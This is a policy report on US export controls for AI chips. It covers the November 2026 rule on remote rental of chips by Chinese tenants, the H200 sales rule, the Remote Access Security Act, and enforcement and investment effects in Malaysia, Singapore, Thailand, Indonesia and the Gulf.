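BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including new licence requirements for chips, import restrictions and a lower standing in the export system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. BIS did not state in its summary how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that tries and fails to stop it. If officials judge mainly by how many chips disappear, a host gets little credit for its efforts,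 the same weakness that the 15% example showed in the earlier model.

BIS has not explained its choice of countries in detail. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the lack of country-by-country evidence and asks whether better enforcement of existing rules would have done as much as new licences. The known cases make the choice of Singapore and Malaysia easy to understand, but they give much less reason to single out Indonesia or Brazil.

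A less noticed part of the rule makes it harder for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips to have unlicensed ones made in Taiwan. When a foundry or packaging company handles an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is in one of those countries.

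### What each company has to know

The tenant rule depends on what a supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, a supplier who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

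Even so, each company in the chain sees only part of the arrangement:

| Company | What it can readily find out | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server maker | The size of the order and who owns the buyer | Tenants who sign up after delivery |
| Data-centre operator | The contract, the payments and the capacity rented | The customer behind a reseller, and what that customer runs |
| Reseller of computing power | Its own customer's identity | Capacity the same customer rents elsewhere |

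The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies when a Chinese company rents through a Japanese or Emirati reseller. But the operator has to find out who the reseller's customer is, and as Mako pointed out, even regulators in Southeast Asia often cannot trace a company's ultimate owner.

A supplier must look into ownership by Chinese investors, but the licence requirement depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A tenant that split off from its Chinese parent and set up in Singapore, as Megaspeed did, might therefore fall outside the rule unless officials could show that it or its ultimate parent was really still headquartered in China.

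### How a tenant could split its use

A Chinese developer could stay below the threshold by renting from several companies. Ten unrelated operators could each provide 700 H100s without reaching 12,000,000 TPP, for a total of 7,000 chips, about nine times as many as the threshold allows at one site. The provision on linked data centres would not clearly apply as long as the sites did not work together as a whole.

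That separation should hinder the training of the largest models much more than it hinders other uses. When a developer trains a single large model, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between distant buildings leave many of them idle. Other work is easy to divide. Ten sites can answer different users' questions, generate separate batches of training data or test different versions of a small model.

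BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether computing power rented by different customers should be added together, because it refers sometimes to power for "an entity" and sometimes to power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, together they use 15.8 million TPP, but no single customer comes close to the limit. An operator that counts them separately may conclude that it needs no licence, while one that counts them together will apply. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key subjects for public comments, and advises companies with several sites to consider serving Chinese customers from separate capacity.

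The measure also limits how much computing a tenant can use at once, rather than its total use over a year. A company that rents 7,600 H100s for 36 days gets about as much computing as one that rents 760 for a year, but the first is at ten times the threshold and the second is right at it. This makes sense if BIS mainly fears large training runs, since developers usually want those finished quickly, but less sense if the concern is the total help Chinese AI companies get from American chips.

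### Whether BIS can process the licences

An operator with existing Chinese tenants must obtain its licence, not just apply for one, within the 90 days. A 1995 executive order gives the reviewing agencies up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application or refer it to the president. An operator that spent a month checking its customers and preparing its application could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS finished its review on time.

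The number of applications could be large. BIS expected its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China to add only about 100 applications a year. The November rule covers chips for every company without an American parent in any of five countries, as well as large Chinese tenancies elsewhere. One licence can cover many machines, so the volume of trade is a poor guide to the workload. But these applications will take longer to judge than those for a simple sale, because an official has to consider who will rent the chips and whether the operator would notice a change.

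Licensing delays work like a partial ban. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that access to competitive chips is critical to a data centre's commercial success. Customers who cannot wait will rent from an American company that needs no country licence. Quick reviews would give BIS strong leverage over operators, since it could attach conditions to each approval and refuse the next one if they broke them.

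The rule's origins add to the doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS must interpret the threshold and issue the licences, but it may not have chosen the threshold or the licence requirement.

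Politics probably affected the timing of the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, over his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported just before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But it also called the rule "long-awaited", and the bill the House passed in January shows that concern about rental was much older than the scandal.

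The department put the rule into effect without first asking for comments, as the 2018 export control law allows. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may still change the threshold or the method of counting, but two-thirds of the 90-day period will have passed by the time comments close.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS presents the tenant rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Morrison Foerster disputes BIS's claims about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers remotely.

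The operators have a strong argument in BIS's advisory opinions. A Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully and then rented them out could reasonably believe that it needed no further permission. BIS also threatens existing operators with future restrictions instead of ordering them to stop, which fits that reading.

BIS would have a better case against some long leases. The 2023 requirement covered chips destined for Chinese-owned companies. If a landlord orders 10,000 chips to a Chinese tenant's specifications, puts them in a separate hall and hands over control of the machines for their whole working life, officials could argue that the chips were always destined for the tenant, even though the landlord owns them on paper. That argument would be much weaker for an ordinary cloud customer who rents a few hundred chips by the hour.

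A company that fears punishment for its old rental contracts may hesitate to apply for a licence, because applying would reveal them to BIS. If BIS clearly promised not to penalise past rentals that followed the old opinions, more companies would probably apply. But some tenants that had found ways around the chip controls would then keep what they had gained.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

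The leading supporters of the November rule present it as part of a firm line on China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Ten months earlier, though, the administration had made it easier to sell China a slightly older chip.

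The January rule's case-by-case review covers the H200 and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
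- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of users from China and several other countries.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Neither its summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions any revision of this policy. A Chinese company that wants the computing power of H200s therefore faces quite different treatment depending on how it gets it:

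| Route | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s shipped from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Buys H200s shipped to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| Has its Malaysian subsidiary buy H200s for use in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rents more than about 760 H200s from a Malaysian operator | Supplier needs a licence; case-by-case review |
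| Rents fewer than that | No licence under the tenant rule |

The two rules are easier to reconcile for newer chips. A B200 exceeds the January policy's performance limit, but a Chinese company could have rented one in Malaysia. The November rule blocks much of that access, so it protects that limit.

The policy is hard to defend for the H200. If a Chinese laboratory rents H200s in Johor, the operator can cut it off, and US officials can put pressure on the operator. Neither is possible once the chips are in Shanghai. Yet the US government may approve a sale to a company in Shanghai while applying a presumption of denial to a sale to that company's subsidiary in Johor. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the 50% limit would also allow up to 500,000 to go to China, more than 600 times the number that triggers a licence requirement for rental.

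An administration that wanted to earn money from older chips while denying China the best ones could still favour this combination. Direct sales bring revenue to an American designer, and the testing requirement lets officials check the chips. But a host government has reason to find the policy unfair, because Washington asks it to turn away Chinese tenants and may then license the sale of similar chips to those tenants in China.

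### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls the movement and use of chips abroad, and BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centres. It therefore largely leaves out the rental of chips located in the United States. A Chinese company that logs in to H100s in Virginia uses chips that never left the United States, so there is no export to license.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers reckless and negligent access as well as deliberate access, so it could be broader than the knowledge test in the November rule.

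The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill that December. The House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect. In March 2026 the legislation was before the Senate Banking Committee, and Latham & Watkins gave it a fair chance of eventually becoming law. The November rule still ties the licence to the chips, which suggests that BIS was working without the new power.

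The bill would not set a threshold or name any countries. BIS would have to decide which items, users and purposes needed a licence, and the controls could extend far beyond AI chips. The Senate's version gives more guidance, mentioning training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

One of the bill's sponsors, Senator Dave McCormick, argued that BIS had no authority under current law to require a licence for remote access. The November rule shows that BIS could do a good deal without the bill, as long as someone was exporting a chip, transferring it or putting it to a new use. Its authority is weakest when an overseas operator installed its chips years ago, serves the same Chinese customer under the same contract and needs no new supplies. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for that customer's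 continued access.

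## Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as enforcers

Of the four Southeast Asian countries in the November rule, Malaysia has gone furthest in controlling AI chips under its own law. Singapore prosecutes people who lie to suppliers but does not enforce foreign export controls. Thailand and Indonesia have mostly reassured investors and advised data-centre operators.

### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

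On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued a directive, with immediate effect, on high-performance AI chips. Anyone planning to export, transship or transit the chips must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they are aware, or have good reason to believe, that the buyer could use them for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that the ministry would "not tolerate the misuse of Malaysia's jurisdiction".

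Malaysia's permit requirement is narrower in the legal text than in news reports, which usually describe it as covering all advanced US chips. The ministry used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods not on Malaysia's main control list. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with anyone engaged in such work. The firm therefore doubted how far the ministry would scrutinise exports with no link to such weapons, including sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

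A Malaysian trader who sends servers to a Chinese missile institute clearly has to notify the ministry. The trader may not have to notify it if the buyer is a Chinese company that runs a shopping app, even though US law forbids the sale without a licence.

Other parts of the directive are closer to the US controls. Its performance thresholds largely copy the American ones, and a permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin. For an Nvidia chip bound for China, that licence would have to come from BIS, which normally refuses it. So when an exporter has to apply for a permit, Malaysia is in effect enforcing the US decision. Baker McKenzie notes that the directive's text does not exclude chips from other countries, although the ministry's press statement mentioned only US-origin chips. Separately, any chip that meets the specifications on Malaysia's main control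 list needs a permit whatever its use.

The permit applies only when chips leave Malaysia. The country requires no licence to import them, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Without a record of which chips arrived and who they were for, officials cannot easily tell whether any are missing.

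### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs has announced two seizures of AI servers since the permit took effect, both in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The details come from The Straits Times and Fortune.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June | 15 October |
| Date of announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
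| Value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | About RM50 million ($12.2 million) |
| Average value per server | About $180,000 | About $410,000 |
| Route disclosed | Through Malaysia to another Asian country | From one Asian country to another |

Officials said both shipments carried false labels and needed a permit for the onward journey. In each case they called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. They withheld the destination, citing continuing investigations, and did not publicly name the companies. They also did not say whether they suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction, so the lawyers' question remains open. The false labels would have given customs a reason to act even without such a suspicion.

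Each October server was worth more than twice as much as a June one, and about as much as an eight-H100 server in the order Liu describes. Customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June.

If that is right, the loss of $13 million of equipment did not put the syndicate out of business. Suppose smugglers pay for their servers in advance and lose them when customs seizes a shipment. If they can resell them for twice what they paid, as the highest black-market prices would allow, customs would have to seize half of all shipments before they lost money. At a margin of about 12%, as in the Singapore case, seizing one shipment in nine would be enough. Customs has not disclosed how many shipments it inspects.

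### The review of past shipments

Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed quickly in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because nobody had supplied credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he added that he could not see which law would allow an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

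On 13 November MITI denied that it had cleared Megaspeed or its subsidiary, Speedmatrix. It said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring, and that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia. The US government announced its licence rule three days later. By 19 November a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), described Speedmatrix as under investigation.

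The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on the same day that Malaysia would review whether chips that had entered or passed through the country had been sent on elsewhere, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that local authorities will carry out the review.

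The review can uncover diversion but has little bearing on rental. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If those chips stayed in Johor, nobody needed a Malaysian export permit. An earlier inquiry had a similar limit. After reports in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI, the government looked for illicit trade in chips and found no evidence of it, but the company could have used the servers without any illicit trade.

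Johari also wanted the accusers to provide proof, saying Malaysia would need to know who had re-exported chips and see the shipping manifests before it could proceed. That is a reasonable standard for a prosecution but a poor way to find smugglers, because the paperwork for a diverted server is usually false.

### Instructions to data centres

Malaysia's government has told data-centre operators to follow the US rules but has not made this a legal requirement. Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the official requirements once it had them. It was still asking US officials about the licences and about services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

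On 24 November, the day after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, MITI announced that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would notify every data-centre operator. The notice advises operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The advice goes further than the US listing, which restricts supplies of goods and technology. It is only advice, but an operator that ignores it could put its supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

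The ministry also corrected one of the US entries. BIS had listed three companies under Malaysia, but Tan reports that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary that does not appear in Malaysia's data-centre records. The correction is a small example of how host governments can help, since they have company and investment records that BIS may lack.

Malaysia is also considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs they are bringing into the country. An inspector could then compare the number of GPUs on site with the number declared and notice a shortfall. But the proposal, as Johari described it, does not mention tenants, so it would do less to show who uses the chips.

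### Malaysia's investment at risk

Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were operating. The 117 would need about 23,500 megawatts at full power (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Current capacity is about 1,400 megawatts, or 6% of that. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that most of the planned industry has not been built. Its owners still have to buy most of their chips, which gives the United States considerable leverage.

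Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. They made up 35.2% of all the investment it approved in that period, compared with 0.4% in 2021. Companies do not always spend the approved amounts. Approvals had also slowed before the November rule, from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year to RM28 billion in the third quarter.

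The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries in the same nine months, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. Some of the Singaporean money may come from Chinese-owned companies based there, so the American lead over China could be smaller than it looks.

China matters more as a customer. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's current capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could power around 500,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, if it ran only AI chips, but some of it certainly runs ordinary servers for shopping sites and social media. Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to at most 49% of the services they offer.

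Lenders reacted before the US rule came out. Banking executives said that by 13 November lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data-centre business, lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value. One investment banker said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it.

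Banks had responded similarly to the threat of secondary sanctions over Russia, by refusing business that might bring them trouble. In Malaysia they did so even though Washington had not threatened to sanction them. Their caution gives operators a strong reason to check their customers, but it can also stop projects that have no Chinese tenants.

The long-term loss is harder to judge. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. The source also said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, partly to lock in the price. Some of the lost capacity may therefore never have had a committed customer.

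### Singapore's law and policy

Singapore decides for itself which strategic exports to control. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for listed military and dual-use goods, and for other goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The list follows international agreements among supplier countries. The US limits on AI chips are national rules, so breaking them is not in itself an offence in Singapore.

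After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use its territory to get around them (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore will also help US officials carry out checks there, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. A week after that statement, Wong said that the two governments were designing a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

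Unlike Malaysia, which wrote part of the US system into its own permit, Singapore keeps US controls out of its law but lets American officials inspect. This preserves the principle that Singapore enforces only its own rules, but it leaves most of the enforcement of US controls to a US agency.

Singapore has the institutions to control AI chip exports to China, but it has chosen not to. In March 2022 it imposed its own controls on exports of electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia, a far less important partner than China.

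Most of the chips billed to Singapore never enter the country, so its customs officers could not seize them even if the law required it. In figures from 2025, only 1% were used there. However, the companies, their directors and their paperwork are in Singapore.

Fraud law suits that situation, as the Aperia case illustrates, but it requires a victim who believed the lie. If a server maker's employees help with the scheme, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, it is harder to prove that the manufacturer was deceived. And a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer may not have lied to anyone.

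Singapore has accepted some inconvenience in return for supplies. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was seeking "trusted access" to US technology for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November, Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, agreed to work on practical arrangements for such access. The two governments also agreed to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Super Micro (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*).

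Cooperation has been slower in practice. In late November the two sides were still trying to find out who had used the chips Megaspeed bought and to verify the purchase documents.

### Thailand

US authorities brought Thailand's most serious known case to light in May 2026, when, Fulcrum reports, they publicly flagged a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme. The company allegedly helped supply diverted Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba. The unnamed intermediary in the Super Micro case allegedly bought a similar amount, $2.5 billion of servers. If the two companies are the same, nearly all of the known alleged diversion went through Southeast Asia. Fulcrum does not make that connection, and the allegation remains unproven.

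Thailand's 2019 export control law, like Malaysia's catch-all clause, focuses on weapons of mass destruction. According to Fulcrum, Thailand is more exposed than its neighbours because data-centre investment has grown rapidly and the Bangkok company was close to a government programme. Investigating that company would therefore also test whether Thai officials were willing to examine their own partners.

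Thailand's Board of Investment said the November rule would not affect the country because the projects the board had approved were transparent and the main digital investors were American companies with their own reporting standards, according to Bangkokbiznews' *BOI Confident US Chip Controls Will Not Affect Thailand* (2026). The central bank forecast a limited impact, with qualifications, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

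The board is right that American ownership helps with the country licence, but it doesn't help with the limit on large Chinese tenants. Thai operators need the licence, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggests the rule could raise costs and give American cloud companies an advantage. The board's job is to attract investment, so it has a reason to play down the risk.

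The Thailand Development Research Institute, a Bangkok think tank, was less confident. It said the rule had shaken a pipeline of data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht, or more than $20 billion. In Bangkokbiznews' *TDRI Says Tighter US Chip Controls Shake Thai Data Centres* (2026), the institute sorts projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies. This is a better guide than a national average, because a data centre that serves Thai banks may be little affected, while one built for a Chinese developer could lose its main customer. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) also identifies computing capacity for Chinese companies as the main source of Thai exposure.

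### Indonesia

Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive law on strategic exports. Its first response to the November rule came from the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, which oversees digital services rather than trade. The minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures on 27 November, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026):

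- The ministry will agree a single national position with other parts of the government.
- It will enforce existing regulations and strengthen oversight to prevent the misuse of data centres.
- It will discuss the licences with US officials so that Indonesian companies that follow the rules can keep buying chips.

Hafid urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computers for. The second request is unusual because it covers how customers use chips that stay in place, while Malaysia's permit and Singapore's fraud cases concern what happens to the hardware. Operators who followed it could notice a customer training a large model while claiming to run some other service. But Hafid gave them no new legal duty, and many cloud companies deliberately avoid looking at their customers' work.

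The minister also pointed out that most of the AI services Indonesians use, including recommender systems, fall outside the rule. That does little to help a company planning a data centre for AI training. Investors are planning such centres. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) links to the agency's report of a $5 billion AI data centre on the island of Batam, near Singapore.

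There is little evidence of diversion through Indonesia. Antara has reported a police investigation into Megaspeed, whose Indonesian subsidiary is one of the seven newly listed companies, but the listing is based only on a risk of diversion.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said that Washington was ready to work with Indonesia, Singapore and others on secure exports, but that only trusted partners would keep their access. He did not say what a government must do to qualify as a trusted partner. By then Nvidia had reportedly halted server shipments to all four countries, regardless of their enforcement records.

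### Enforcement and US pressure

Malaysia's main measures came soon after American demands or decisions. Singapore's first investigation is the clearest exception.

| Action by the host | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore opens investigations into server purchases | February 2025 | An anonymous tip |
| Malaysia introduces its permit | July 2025 | A US request to monitor shipments |
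| Malaysia seizes 72 servers | June 2026 | No known US request |
| Malaysia seizes 30 servers | October 2026 | No known US request |
| Malaysia considers a disclosure law | 12 November 2026 | The Nvidia scandal and expected US controls |
| Malaysia advises operators to avoid seven companies | 24 November 2026 | The US listing a day earlier |
| Indonesia announces three measures | 27 November 2026 | The US licence rule |

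Reuters and the Associated Press both attribute Malaysia's permit to pressure from Washington. The timing fits, since the trade minister had described the US request in March 2025. By July, according to Fulcrum, Washington was also preparing licence requirements for chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. If Malaysia hoped its own permit would prevent those requirements, it gained only 16 months.

The two seizures suggest that checking for the permit has since become a routine part of customs work. Undisclosed US intelligence may have led officers to the shipments, but they can inspect cargo at an airport without it.

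Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the police started their investigation before they knew of the American one, so Washington does not seem to have ordered it. However, the police were enforcing Singapore's fraud laws, and the alleged fraud served a business that the chip controls had created.

Pressure has also worked without any legal change. Malaysian lenders stopped half of their deals before the licence rule existed, and Malaysia's advice to operators followed the Entity List by a day. This fits the earlier model of a host government's choice, although none of the four governments can yet show any gain from cooperating.

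### The share of trade affected

Malaysia has seized very little compared with the estimated trade. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, the total was 816 chips, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents even if every one was a B200. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling into China in 2025 works out at around 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than 200 times as many as in both seizures together.

Singapore's cases involve more equipment than Malaysia's. Epoch AI attributes about 15,600 H100-equivalents to Aperia and the fourth defendant, or 2.4% of its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Malaysia stopped a small number of servers before they reached their destination. In Singapore, the arrests came after most of the servers had changed hands, and the authorities have mainly pursued the people and the money.

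These shares don't count any shipments that the permit deterred. Some traders may have given up when it took effect, and others may have moved elsewhere. The Straits Times has published a report that Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Japan. A fall in Malaysia's traffic would matter much less if the same chips went through Japan instead.

Before the US rule, none of the four countries had reduced chip rental by law. Chinese tenants in Malaysia alone may use as much computing power as several hundred thousand H100s provide, and the permit doesn't affect any of it. The largest gap in the host countries' enforcement is therefore a business that their governments invited in and that was legal under their own laws.

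### Chinese tenants and neutrality

Chinese demand accounts for a large part of the region's data-centre industry, though estimates vary widely. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) estimates that about 32–63% of Southeast Asian capacity has links to China.

Stopping rental therefore costs a host country much more than stopping smuggling. In addition to the lost rent, it may face banks worried about their loans to operators and a local grid with new capacity that nobody needs. This probably explains why Malaysia has acted most firmly against re-exports while treating the use of chips inside the country as legitimate business.

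Neutrality also affects how these governments describe their actions. Malaysia presents its review as a matter of domestic law, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim stressed that the country is a trading nation that welcomes investment. Singapore speaks of protecting its reputation. Indonesian officials have said there is room for both Chinese and American AI projects. This lets each government cooperate with Washington without endorsing the aim of holding back China's AI industry, much as the neutral countries did under CoCom.

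A government that enforces only its own laws can stop a false customs declaration, but it needs a new law to order a data centre to turn away a Chinese customer. Malaysia could pass its disclosure law on the grounds that any country should know what is in its data centres, but a ban on Chinese tenants would be much harder to present as neutral. So far, all four governments have left that decision to Washington and the data centre operators.

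## Chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It agreed before its largest site existed, whereas data-centre companies in Southeast Asia took on Chinese tenants before the United States objected.

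The Gulf also has far fewer buyers than Malaysia. The main Emirati one is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The main Saudi one is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Both countries have needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023, so Washington could negotiate terms with each buyer before the chips arrived. In Malaysia it had to deal with 117 approved projects, many of them already under way.

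US officials usually know who owns a Gulf chip buyer, but punishing one is harder. A penalty against G42, for example, would cause a dispute with the Emirati ruling family.

### G42's break with China

G42 used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its links to China. G42 denied wrongdoing.

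G42 had already begun to reduce its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. Two months later the newspaper reported that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave security assurances to the US and Emirati governments in an agreement they called binding but did not publish.

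Smith later told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. The undertakings resemble the EU's contract clause against re-export to Russia but are stronger, because G42, unlike a shell company, has assets abroad and will need American suppliers for years. But Microsoft would have to bring the case, and it would be seeking penalties from a company it partly owns.

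Selling the shares and removing Huawei equipment cost G42 money, so these steps are better evidence of a break than a promise would be. They are weaker evidence that personal contacts or informal exchanges of know-how have ended, since outsiders can't easily observe those.

Microsoft has also given the clearest public figure for chips delivered to the Gulf. In November 2025 it said it had computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 A100s, or about 6,800 H100s. It had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, for which it planned to use GB300s. By the US legal measure of performance, 60,400 A100s equal only about 5,000 GB300s.

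### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a much larger project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies.

The agreement reserves the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work together on "know your customer" checks, in which a supplier establishes who its customers are.

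These terms restrict who may run the machines more tightly than who may use them. A hyperscaler rents to thousands of customers, and the campus is meant to serve everyone within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, nearly half of the world's population. A Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in a neighbouring country could apply for an account like any other customer, and the American company would have to identify it as Chinese-owned.

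Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Neither government appears to have published the full text of the agreement. The later licences were for far fewer chips.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026.

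### Licences for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). The department said both companies would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish.

By the US legal measure, 35,000 GB300s have about the same processing power as 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most second-tier countries by the end of 2027. But CSIS calculated that a company approved as a "national validated end user" under that rule could have had up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the same date.

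The old scheme was stricter on paper, and its terms were public. CSIS counted 19 requirements for companies seeking a universal authorisation, including reports on where chips were installed, staff vetting and the disposal of old equipment. Only the companies and the two governments know the conditions on the G42 and Humain licences, so no one else can assess whether the companies are complying.

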